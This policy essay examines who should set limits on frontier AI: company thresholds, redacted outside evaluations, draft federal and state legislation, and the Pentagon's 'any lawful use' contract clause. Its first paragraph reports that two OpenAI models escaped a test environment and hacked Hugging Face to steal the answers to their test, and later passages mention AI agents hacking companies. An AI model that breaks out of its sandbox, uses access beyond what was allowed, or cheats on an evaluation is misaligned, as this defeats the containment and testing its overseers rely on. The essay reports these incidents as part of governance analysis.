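OpenAI faced such a judgment in July. It disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Several outside experts told Fortune that the episode may have met OpenAI's definition of "critical" risk, the level at which the company had pledged to pause development until it could build better controls. By the end of July, Nolan wrote, OpenAI had not confirmed whether the episode met that definition. The company shut down the research prototype involved, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone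 to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused parts of its frontier development.

In September, OpenAI announced that a different model, Astra, had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the company released the model broadly anyway, but at first limited the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers. This may be consistent with the policy if the limits on access counted as adequate controls, which OpenAI itself decided they did.

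Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its public report for August, the company described the speed-up from AI as large but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and had read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. No one can measure research productivity precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from two, so the public wording was a choice about how to describe a borderline result.

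METR estimated on November 5 that the models were improving about twice as fast as before. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than on what it had observed from current models. Counting a forecast against itself was very cautious, and Anthropic deserves some credit for that. But outsiders will struggle to check a threshold that depends on the company's own forecast.

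AI companies decide how much outside evaluators see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. Anthropic said it wanted public accountability for its decisions but could not publish everything relevant, because some information could help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

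METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic used its redaction rights to remove most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. This protects readers, who at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

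The stated reason for the redactions is hard to assess because helping rivals speed up would harm Anthropic's business, and would also harm safety if the whole field is already moving too fast. An outsider cannot tell from the redactions which concern mattered more, and METR had no regulator to appeal to. OpenAI made similar arrangements in mid-November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it announced agreements with four organizations, including METR. They may publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

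State laws cover some of these decisions. California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and New York and Illinois will from January 2027. After reports of AI agents hacking companies, the laws' lead sponsors called the behavior "alarming" and a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Having to publish a framework makes it harder for a company to abandon its thresholds quietly, but the company still chooses most of what the framework contains.

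### What gave each party its control

According to the default decision-maker argument, who sets a limit depends mainly on who controls the model and the money. This fits the Mythos Preview case well, because only Anthropic could supply the model and its refusal kept the model out of general use. In the dispute with the Pentagon, by contrast, the department could turn to other suppliers. Anthropic's lead over its competitors did not last long, though. By July, officials thought that an OpenAI model had capabilities like those of Anthropic's newer models. A developer that withholds a capability can delay its spread for roughly as long as the developer stays ahead of its competitors. That may be long enough to patch important software, but it is too short for a lasting policy.

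The cryptography case fits the argument less neatly. The NSA did not control the models and, as far as anyone has reported, was not paying for the research. If it did ask for a pause, its influence came from its expertise and from the government's power to penalize the company for refusing. Anthropic had lost the use of two models for 18 days in June, and no company in its position could treat an official request as optional. There is no public evidence that anybody made a threat. Still, the argument must include parties that control neither the model nor the budget but can punish a refusal by other means. Hegseth's supply chain designation was an open example of such punishment.

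A developer sets its own pace. It can train its next model without the agreement of its buyers or anyone else, and the work continues unless the company stops it. A voluntary threshold matters only if the people who wrote it are willing to apply it against their own commercial interest.

The decisions in these cases are also harder to challenge in court than the Pentagon's designation. Anthropic could sue over the designation because Hegseth had signed a formal order under a statute. A judge has much less to review in a private request, and a customer who cannot get Mythos Preview has no general right to buy it. General laws still apply in limited ways. For example, a company preparing to sell shares can be liable if it misleads investors about whether it has met a threshold. But securities law protects investors, and a judge applying it would not consider whether the company should have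 kept training.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Some of the people who make these decisions have asked the government to prepare to take over the one about pace. More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from late July. They warned that AI could soon automate AI research and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace that development deliberately.

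Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune that they "don't want a pause" but want the option of one, with support from a third party. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or a particular statute. They went to the government because a company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem in the same way. OpenAI's partial pause after the Hugging Face breach shows that a company can stop some work by itself after an accident, but it is weak evidence that one could hold back for long while its competitors carried on.

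Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Most employees did not sign. According to a count that the blogger thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google signed, based on rough headcounts from LinkedIn. He also quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought the letter was far too mild about the danger.

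Existing law may prevent the companies from solving the problem among themselves. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, another signatory, pointed out that coordinating a slowdown raises antitrust issues, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. The companies could probably do some of the technical work, such as developing ways to verify that a competitor has slowed down, without agreeing to slow down themselves. An agreement to slow down would be much safer legally if Congress or the antitrust authorities had approved it.

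Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, agreed with his company's stated position that democratic processes, not individual labs, should settle the pace of progress. He added that "Democratic decisions are impossible if the public and policymakers don't have the information". The companies withheld some of that information in the autumn, when Anthropic redacted METR's evidence and both companies kept their cryptographic methods secret. Publishing all of it could help attackers or speed up rivals. Congress already hears classified evidence on intelligence matters in closed session, and it could ask to hear this information the same way.

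## The view that legislatures should decide

In February 2026, while Hegseth and Amodei were still arguing over contract terms, two commentators wrote that Congress should set the rules for military AI instead. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, objected to the negotiation itself. Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, reached the same conclusion six days later, on the eve of Hegseth's deadline. Their sympathies differ. Rozenshtein, a law professor, says he does not trust the Trump administration to stay within the law. Castro, who works at a think tank with some corporate funding, accepts that the Pentagon cannot let a supplier's ideology undermine lawful operations.

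Two advocacy organizations have since recommended legislation to Congress. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October, asks for safeguards in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants a law that guarantees a human a minimum time to decide before an autonomous weapon kills.

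### Legitimacy

Rozenshtein argues mainly on grounds of legitimacy that decisions about government power "should be made through democratic processes," not by companies through product design. Nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then tell the military which missions to fly. The principle also weighs against letting Hegseth decide, because a defense secretary answers to the president and a chief executive to a board, and neither has to defend a rule in public before imposing it. Lawmakers vote on the record, and voters can remove them. Castro adds that the United States contrasts its open institutions with those of authoritarian states, a contrast that is harder to draw if officials govern AI by ultimatum behind closed doors.

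Rozenshtein thinks it is too easy to side with Anthropic against this particular administration, so he considers a different president and company. His example has a more ordinary president in 2029, from either party, and a supplier such as Elon Musk's xAI, whose model Grok the current administration has put on classified Pentagon networks. If xAI refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement, many people who sided with Anthropic would want that president to be free to drop xAI. Anyone who would want that cannot object in principle to Hegseth dropping Anthropic.

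This test is a good way to take partisanship out of the question, but it shows only that a government may change suppliers, which Anthropic never disputed. It does not justify punishing the supplier that loses the contract, and Rozenshtein himself thought the department's threat was disproportionate.

The same test applies to Congress. Someone who wants lawmakers to ban mass surveillance would have to imagine the other party in control and voting to authorize it. The resulting law could be worse than Anthropic's contract. People who think legislatures should decide have to accept that risk, but they can reasonably say that a bad law is at least public and that they can campaign to repeal it.

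Hegseth could reply to the legitimacy argument that Congress has already forbidden what it wants forbidden, and that "any lawful use" respects its choices. Rozenshtein answers, much as Amodei did, that the surveillance laws are older than the technology, so Congress never considered the question. That answer is convincing for surveillance but weaker for autonomous weapons. As ARI points out, the Phalanx gun, the Aegis warship system and the Patriot missile battery have been able to select and engage targets under defined conditions for decades. Congress knew about them and did not prohibit them. ARI's best response is that engineers could trace why the older systems fired, whereas a trained model can fail without warning when conditions differ from its training data. Congress has had much less time to consider that risk than it had to consider the older systems.

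### Durability and generality

A statute can outlast the people who negotiate contracts. Rozenshtein does not want the rules for military AI to depend on "the ethical commitments of whichever CEO happens to be in charge", or on the politics of the current defense secretary. The events of 2026 support him, since the department used Claude under Anthropic's limits for more than a year until Hegseth decided otherwise, and Hegseth's successor could reverse his order with another memorandum. Castro expects companies and officials to treat a guardrail as negotiable if contract pressure can remove it, but he argues that guardrails in law "can become stable expectations". He also warns that some companies may leave the federal market if they must give up every condition to sell to it, and that others may weaken their safeguards to stay.

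American statutes last because they are hard to change. Repeal takes a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and either the president's signature or two thirds of both chambers. The same hurdles protect bad rules and make new statutes slow to pass, so a legislature cannot have the durability without some of the delay. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a House draft on frontier AI in June and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. They argued that policy in this area "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A law written by one party might remain in statute while the other party's officials decline to enforce it.

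A statute binds every supplier and buyer within its scope, whereas Anthropic's refusal bound only Anthropic. Rozenshtein predicted that if the company held firm, the government would get its AI from someone else. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the department. "Only legislation creates constraints that survive a change of AI supplier," Rozenshtein writes. In his view, Congress could tell the military which systems it may buy and on what conditions, and tell companies what they must or must not build into the systems they sell to the government.

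This is probably the hardest of the three arguments to answer, because no single company or official can set a general rule. But legislators can limit what a law covers, and they often exempt the military. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military or defense purposes. American law also has little effect on developers in China, so anyone who thinks a rule will help a rival will want to know how else the government plans to deal with that rival.

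### How a statute can keep up

Amodei wants Congress to act, but in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he also describes why it may fail. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. He notes that four years earlier AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code, whereas the leading developers now rely on them for most of their programming.

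A legislature can decide in advance who may prohibit a model or use, what test that person must apply, and what happens if no one makes a decision. Officials can then make the individual decisions as fast as events require. The objection that legislatures are too slow would be decisive if Congress had to vote on each model and each use, but it doesn't have to. Lawmakers can write a law that delegates these decisions in several ways, and all of them have drawbacks.

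One option is for a legislature to set a broad standard instead of a technical rule. Suppose a rule bars the army from fielding any targeting model with an error rate above 2% on a named test. Developers will learn to pass the test, and within a year it may no longer resemble the conditions in which the army uses the model. A standard might instead require that a commander can understand and stop every attack, which would still make sense after several changes of technology. The drawback is that nobody knows quite what a standard requires until someone applies it. In a secret military program, the department itself usually does that, and no plaintiff is in a position to complain. The phrase "to the extent practical" in the 2026 defense act has this weakness.

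Another option is to delegate the details to an agency, which can hire engineers and change a rule without a vote in Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, the House draft would give oversight to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that already works with the leading developers on a voluntary basis. The draft would establish the center in law and give it $300 million over three years. Agencies act faster than Congress, but they must ordinarily publish a proposed rule, take comments and answer the important ones. This often takes a year or more, and opponents can then sue.

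Those lawsuits have become riskier for agencies since June 2024, when the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. For forty years, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Now they decide for themselves what the statute means. If Congress orders tests for "dangerous" models, and the agency applies the rule to a model that is dangerous only because it speeds up AI research, a judge who reads the word differently can strike the rule down. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion. If the law covers "any model that the Secretary finds dangerous, considering the following factors", a court checks mainly whether the Secretary considered the factors and gave sensible reasons. But Congress then has to foresee where the agency will need discretion, which is hardest for a technology that changes quickly. The Court also expects clear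 wording in the statute before an agency decides a matter of vast economic and political significance, and an order to stop a training run that costs billions of dollars could well count as one.

A law can also set a threshold that triggers duties automatically, as a framework Anthropic published in June would. According to Quartz (2026), it would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. A company can tell from its own records whether the law applies, and no official has to pick out the model. But computation is only a proxy for what a model can do. If training methods become three times as efficient, a developer can build an equally capable model with a third of the computation and may fall below the threshold. A threshold based on capability would avoid this problem,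 but someone would have to measure capability. Anthropic had trouble saying whether AI had doubled its research speed, which suggests that such measurements will be open to dispute. Congress could let an agency adjust the numbers, but that would raise all the difficulties of delegation.

ARI, for example, proposes a default ban that officials may lift, under which an autonomous weapon could not make a lethal attack unless a human had at least five seconds to decide. Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress, and the ban would exempt defensive systems that have to fire at once. The proposal is meant to reverse the effect of legal silence, which now lets the department field a weapon unless a rule forbids it. Someone would instead have to justify removing the human from the decision.

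The five-second minimum is itself doubtful. ARI cites research, including a laboratory study of people in automated cars, to show that a person needs about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation and gains little after seven. But it also discusses a Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003, killing its crew. The operator had less than ten seconds, and ARI says the difference between automatic and manual control becomes meaningless in such a short time. The minimum would permit such an engagement. ARI concedes that the delay is necessary but not sufficient for human judgment. Even so, a commander could satisfy the law with an operator who always presses "yes".

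Another drawback of waivers is that Congress has little power to reverse them. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which had let a single chamber cancel an executive decision. Congress now has to pass a new law, which the president can veto. Notifying Congress is therefore useful mainly when lawmakers are willing to hold hearings or cut budgets. Hegseth's designation of Anthropic took effect even though his letters to Congress were incomplete.

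ARI also wants the military to certify AI systems before awarding contracts, using a document that lists each system's known failures and the situations in which nobody should use it. Its reason is a good argument against delay in general: "Programs in procurement acquire constituencies; fielded systems acquire operational dependencies." Michael was shocked by how much the department relied on Claude, which suggests that such dependence can develop within about a year.

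Finally, Congress can put its rules into a bill that it passes every year, as the Center for American Progress proposes with the defense authorization act. A provision that fails one year can return the next, and lawmakers can revise a figure set the year before without campaigning for a separate bill. An annual bill is still slow compared with the 49 days between Hegseth's memorandum and Trump's ban. Congressional leaders also settle much of the final text in private, and members then vote yes or no on a package that includes unrelated matters such as soldiers' pay and shipbuilding. A surveillance rule passed this way has less democratic legitimacy than one that members debated on its own.

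Most of these techniques gain speed by moving decisions away from elected members, which weakens the legitimacy argument somewhat. The argument survives because an official acting under a statute must apply a test that the public can read and a court can usually enforce. When Lutnick restricted two of Anthropic's models by letter in June, he acted very quickly and under almost none of those limits. Two proposals from Anthropic in the autumn differ mainly in how much freedom such an official should have.

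### The bill Anthropic circulated

Both leading developers have asked Congress for a federal law. OpenAI published a blueprint in June, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines it provision by provision. Anthropic went further and drafted a bill, which it showed confidentially to a few congressional offices before Politico published it on October 16. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) dates the last edits to September 29.

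Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a developer's models. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it. Commerce could then petition a federal judge in Washington, who could halt the model for 45 days. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

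Safety advocates were angry, mostly because they thought the FRONTIER Act was stronger. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) gives the fullest criticism. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would certify themselves, whereas the House bill would set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". This matters because the evaluator a company chose would probably be the government's main source of information about what was going on inside the company.

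Hashim's other main complaint is that blocking a model would be very hard. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. That goes well beyond *Loper Bright*, which ended deference to agencies on what statutes mean but left judges free to respect their findings of technical fact. A judge with no background in biology would have to decide afresh whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not mention the harm of leaving the model alone. But Commerce could not win without showing a danger to the public, so a judge would be unlikely to overlook that harm.

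The draft was also rigid. It would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, and it would override many state laws on frontier AI. If the rules proved too weak, only Congress could strengthen them. Anthropic wrote triggers into the statute and delegated almost nothing, although it expected the technology to change faster than Congress could act. Hashim does consider the draft better than the House bill on company security, failures of containment and automated AI research.

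*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints, with hostile commentary, a statement defending the draft by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the language on state law was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. He wrote that the damage threshold came directly from California law and might need another look. He compared the bill's approach to blocking models with laws on workplace and chemical hazards, under which a court can act urgently, and said a power to halt a model needs protection against abuse.

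Mowshowitz answered that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. It had already done this to Fable 5 in June, in what he called a "terrible ad hoc fashion", and he thought a formal power that could be challenged quickly in court would be much better.

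He has the stronger argument on timing. Blocking a safe model for two weeks deprives the developer of revenue and customers of a product, but if a judge takes two weeks to block a dangerous model, attackers may already have used it. Still, Anthropic had good reason to fear the power it was trying to limit, because it had faced a supply chain designation and an export order within four months. Congress could address both concerns by letting officials issue orders that take effect immediately but lapse within days unless a court confirms them.

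It is also somewhat unclear how the draft would have affected the government's existing powers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's finding that the draft barred every other "department, agency, or officer" from suspending a model. Cimino said the draft did not replace export controls or other national security authorities. Those statements are hard to reconcile, since Lutnick's export order had worked as a suspension.

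### Amodei's November proposal

On November 30, six weeks after the leak, Amodei (2026) asked for a much stronger law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though he calls the proposal an early outline. He still thinks a halt to AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. But he wants the law to require all developers to go slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

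The outline has five parts. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and they would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. A waiting period would keep a much stronger model from immediately helping to build its successors. Finally, the law would moderate the pace of the whole industry. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes the most important provision, which would let the government block both releases and "internal frontier training/deployments" that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wanted a "well-defined administrative process" to keep such decisions from being arbitrary or secret.

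| | **Anthropic's draft bill** | **Amodei's November outline** |
|---|---|---|
| **Who examines a model** | Self-certified evaluators, whom the developer may pay | Agencies or licensed testers, plus evaluators inside the company |
| **Who can stop it** | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | The government, through an administrative process |
| **What they can stop** | Release or use | Release, internal use and training |
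| **On what grounds** | An imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured | An unacceptable risk to the public, or capabilities that outrun safeguards |
| **How fast** | 72 hours for the evaluator's report, then as long as the petition takes | As fast as the process allows; the waiting period needs no order |
| **Stricter state laws** | Mostly overridden on frontier safety | Mostly left in place |

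The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, thinks the outline comes close to requiring a licence to train, since an agency could stop a model that was too capable for its safeguards even if no disaster was imminent. He also reports that Amodei had considered limiting the computing power companies use for capabilities research. Amodei now prefers capability thresholds run by a qualified agency, because they reward developers for making their models safer. The agency would need to exercise a great deal of technical judgment. After *Loper Bright*, Congress would have to grant that discretion explicitly, or courts would probably not uphold it.

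The waiting period is the part of the proposal that best answers the pacing problem, because the delay begins without any official having to act. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Suppose a developer finishes a frontier model every six months and uses each one to help build the next. A 90-day wait would remove half of that help, and a 60-day wait would remove a third. The developer could keep using its older model during the wait, so the next model would arrive less than 90 days late. Someone would still have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable than the last, and a developer in a hurry would have a strong reason to call its new model a minor update.

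Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a waiting period, but its chief executive, Amodei, set it at 14 days even though he thinks the right wait is at least 60. On the same assumptions, 14 days removes about a thirteenth of the help. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to the pressure on AI companies to keep pace and satisfy investors. Amodei said the period might grow, and the company also put off training its next model from November to January at the earliest. Still, his choice of 14 days is good evidence for the generality argument, which he makes himself when he warns against trusting large companies to regulate themselves, since "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

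OpenAI published its own essay the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on capability that would rise as safeguards improved. According to Parekh, they named no role for government and no means of enforcement.

Congress may not be able to enact anything like Amodei's outline soon. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both chambers in January and have promised comprehensive legislation. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto anything they passed, and that a veto-proof bipartisan majority was possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing.

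A state legislature has moved faster. On December 8, eight days after Amodei's essay, a California senator introduced a bill that would make the largest developers wait before using a new model for AI research and cap the share of computing power they use for that research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsoring organizations, say in *Analyzing SB 27* that both limits would begin on April 1, 2027. The president cannot veto a California law, though the companies could challenge it in court and Congress could override it.

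## The view that the government should decide as buyer

Hegseth thinks the law already limits the armed forces, and that where it leaves a choice open, the officials who run them should decide how to use AI. He does not think the military has to wait for Congress to make that choice. The department can make it by writing the terms it wants into its contracts and buying from whoever accepts them.

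### Who answers for a war

The main argument for this view is accountability. If an American strike kills civilians because a model misidentified a building, voters can turn against the president, Congress can summon the secretary of defense, and a commander who broke the law of war can face a court-martial. The chief executive whose company built the model answers to a board. Hegseth treats this as a matter of principle, calling Anthropic's stance "fundamentally incompatible with American principles" in a post quoted by Good Morning America.

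The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington appeals court. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, its chief legal officer, O'Neill (2026), argues that decisions about fighting must stay with constitutionally accountable officials. She writes that "operational control can't rest with a private permission structure."

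This argument would hold even if Anthropic's two limits were good ones, because the next company might choose worse ones and nobody can vote it out. Rozenshtein makes a similar argument about companies, but he would give the decision to Congress, while AFPI would leave it with the executive. The executive has practical advantages, since it can act within days and employs the people who know the operations.

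AFPI's other argument is about reliability. Armies train and plan around the tools they have. If an intelligence unit has reassigned its analysts because a model does their work, a dispute over terms could leave it without the analysts or the model. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, issued the day after Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in August, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier who can withhold, alter or condition access creates an operational risk "even without an intent to sabotage". This argument is stronger than the sabotage argument in Michael's memo because it needs no evidence of bad faith. O’Neill notes that when the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it said the dispute involved "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

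A military force can plan around a limit it knows about in advance, such as the range of an aircraft. Planning is much harder when a supplier may add limits later. Anthropic's two exclusions were in its terms from the start, so O'Neill is wrong to suggest that the company "later objected" to those uses. The department had more reason to worry about Anthropic's reported offer to grant exceptions by telephone and its question about the Venezuela raid, because both were signs that the company might exercise discretion during an operation.

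Thayer accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". He objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems and then withholds some lawful uses. The department seems to make a similar distinction. In February, according to Tom's Hardware, Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon competition to build drone swarms after an internal ethics review. The department still signed a classified agreement with the company in April.

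### The comparison with a fighter jet

Hegseth defended his position at a budget hearing on April 30, saying Anthropic's terms were "like Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at" (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026).

The comparison with Boeing is effective because hardly anyone wants Boeing to choose targets. But Boeing also tells the Air Force how fast an aircraft can safely fly and which weapons it can carry, and generals don't regard this as an attempt to command the Air Force. Amodei's claim that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons is the same kind of statement about a product's limits.

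Hegseth could answer that a flight manual only gives advice, even if it is well founded. The military certifies its own aircraft, and a commander in an emergency can accept the risk of exceeding a limit. Anthropic, by contrast, wanted its limit to bind the department. Under a contract modelled on the sale of a jet, Anthropic would declare Claude unfit to choose targets, and the department would decide how to respond. The warning would provide safety only to the extent that the department heeded it.

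The comparison supports Hegseth's position better on surveillance. Anthropic's main fear was that Claude would be good at analysing Americans' data, and a manufacturer that withholds a product because it works too well comes closer to choosing the buyer's missions. Still, "who we can shoot at" overstates what the company asked for. Its request was more like Boeing selling an aircraft on condition that nobody used it against Americans at home. A buyer with no such plans might accept that condition but might also resent being asked.

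A jet is also a more finished product than an AI model. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that AI, unlike a gun or a jet engine, keeps acquiring new possible uses on the battlefield. Engineers can test an aircraft against the missions they designed it for, but they cannot test a general-purpose model for every use, and Hegseth wants each new version within 30 days of its release.

The department knows that it needs the developers' judgment, because it is paying for their advice. Its 2025 contracts with four developers schedule "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to warn the military about dangers in coming models, according to passages reproduced by the AI Now Institute. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist, doubts that the companies are as good at this as the contracts imply. But if they are good enough to advise the department on what could go wrong, the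 department should take them seriously when they say a use is unsafe, even if it makes the final decision.

### What the January memorandum orders

Government buyers often use standard clauses, which officials insert in every contract of a given type. In his memorandum of January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered such a clause for AI. He wrote that the Department of War must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He therefore gave his acquisition chief 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured".

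A clause allowing any lawful use changes which party is at fault in a dispute. Suppose a developer's usage policy forbids bulk analysis of location data, and the department lawfully does one anyway. If the policy is part of the contract, the department has broken the contract, and the developer may be able to withdraw access. If the contract instead contains the clause and gives it precedence over the policy, the department has kept to the contract, and a developer that blocks the analysis is in breach. The clause cannot make an illegal use legal, but the department's lawyers will usually be the first to judge what the law permits.

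Hegseth's order is broad. He set no minimum contract value and made no distinction between weapons and office software. The words "through which" seem to cover contracts with firms such as Palantir, which supply another company's model inside their own products. But he did not draft the clause or define "AI services". He also did not say what should happen to existing contracts, which the department often cannot change without the seller's consent.

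He also did not mention subcontractors. The clause can still affect them, because a company cannot sell rights it does not have. If Palantir promises the department any lawful use of a system that runs on Claude, Palantir needs the same permission from Anthropic. In its talks with Anthropic, the department also asked directly for terms that covered its contractors and their subcontractors.

Hegseth's memorandum also gave suppliers some reason to worry about the department's safeguards. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that models do not reliably do what people intend. He listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He may be right about speed if China is moving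 as fast as he thinks. But where no statute limits a use, the case for trusting the department as buyer depends on its internal rules, and Hegseth was making those rules easier to waive.

### The civilian version

GSA's March draft of a similar clause for civilian agencies would have required contractors to make sure that their AI providers accepted use for any "lawful Government purpose", according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). The law firm Baker Botts adds that the government's licence would have been irrevocable and would have overridden conflicting commercial terms.

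Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to certify that its AI provider complied with every part of the clause, although it got access to the model by clicking to accept standard terms it could not negotiate. It would have to give up the federal sale, sign and hope the question never came up, or persuade a much larger supplier to change its terms.

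GSA's revised draft of June 17 narrowed the licence. According to Crowell & Moring, it also required officials to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) notes that the draft was still a proposal and would impose obligations if GSA finalized it.

Suppliers could object to GSA's clause together because the agency had published it and asked for comments. The Department of Defense negotiated with each developer separately and in private, so a company that objected could not be sure that any other would. This may partly explain why the outcomes differed, although the military also had stronger reasons to insist.

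### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its agreement on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline, and published the main passages a day later. The wording in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows the department to use the models "for all lawful purposes", but the models may not direct autonomous weapons on their own if a law, a regulation or "Department policy" requires human control.

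The second half of that sentence greatly weakens the limit. Directive 3000.09 does not require a human decision on each attack, so what OpenAI's limit forbids depends largely on a policy the buyer wrote. OpenAI says its contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the department cannot loosen the limit by changing its policy. The published passages support this for the directive, because they cite it by date, but less clearly for the general phrase "Department policy".

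On March 2 the two sides added a ban on intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The new language also rules out deliberate tracking with personal data the government has bought. The department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

OpenAI relies more on technical control than on this wording. Its models run only in the cloud, it keeps "full discretion" over the safety filters, and its own security-cleared staff work with the users. It says it can check for itself whether anyone crosses its limits and could end the contract if the department broke the terms.

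These arrangements are hard to reconcile with the principle that Hegseth was defending. If one of OpenAI's filters blocks a lawful request during an operation, a private company has refused the military. The soldier may also find that refusal harder to predict than one based on Anthropic's two written exclusions. Perhaps the department minded Anthropic's public stand more than the possibility of refusal, or trusted OpenAI to use its discretion sparingly.

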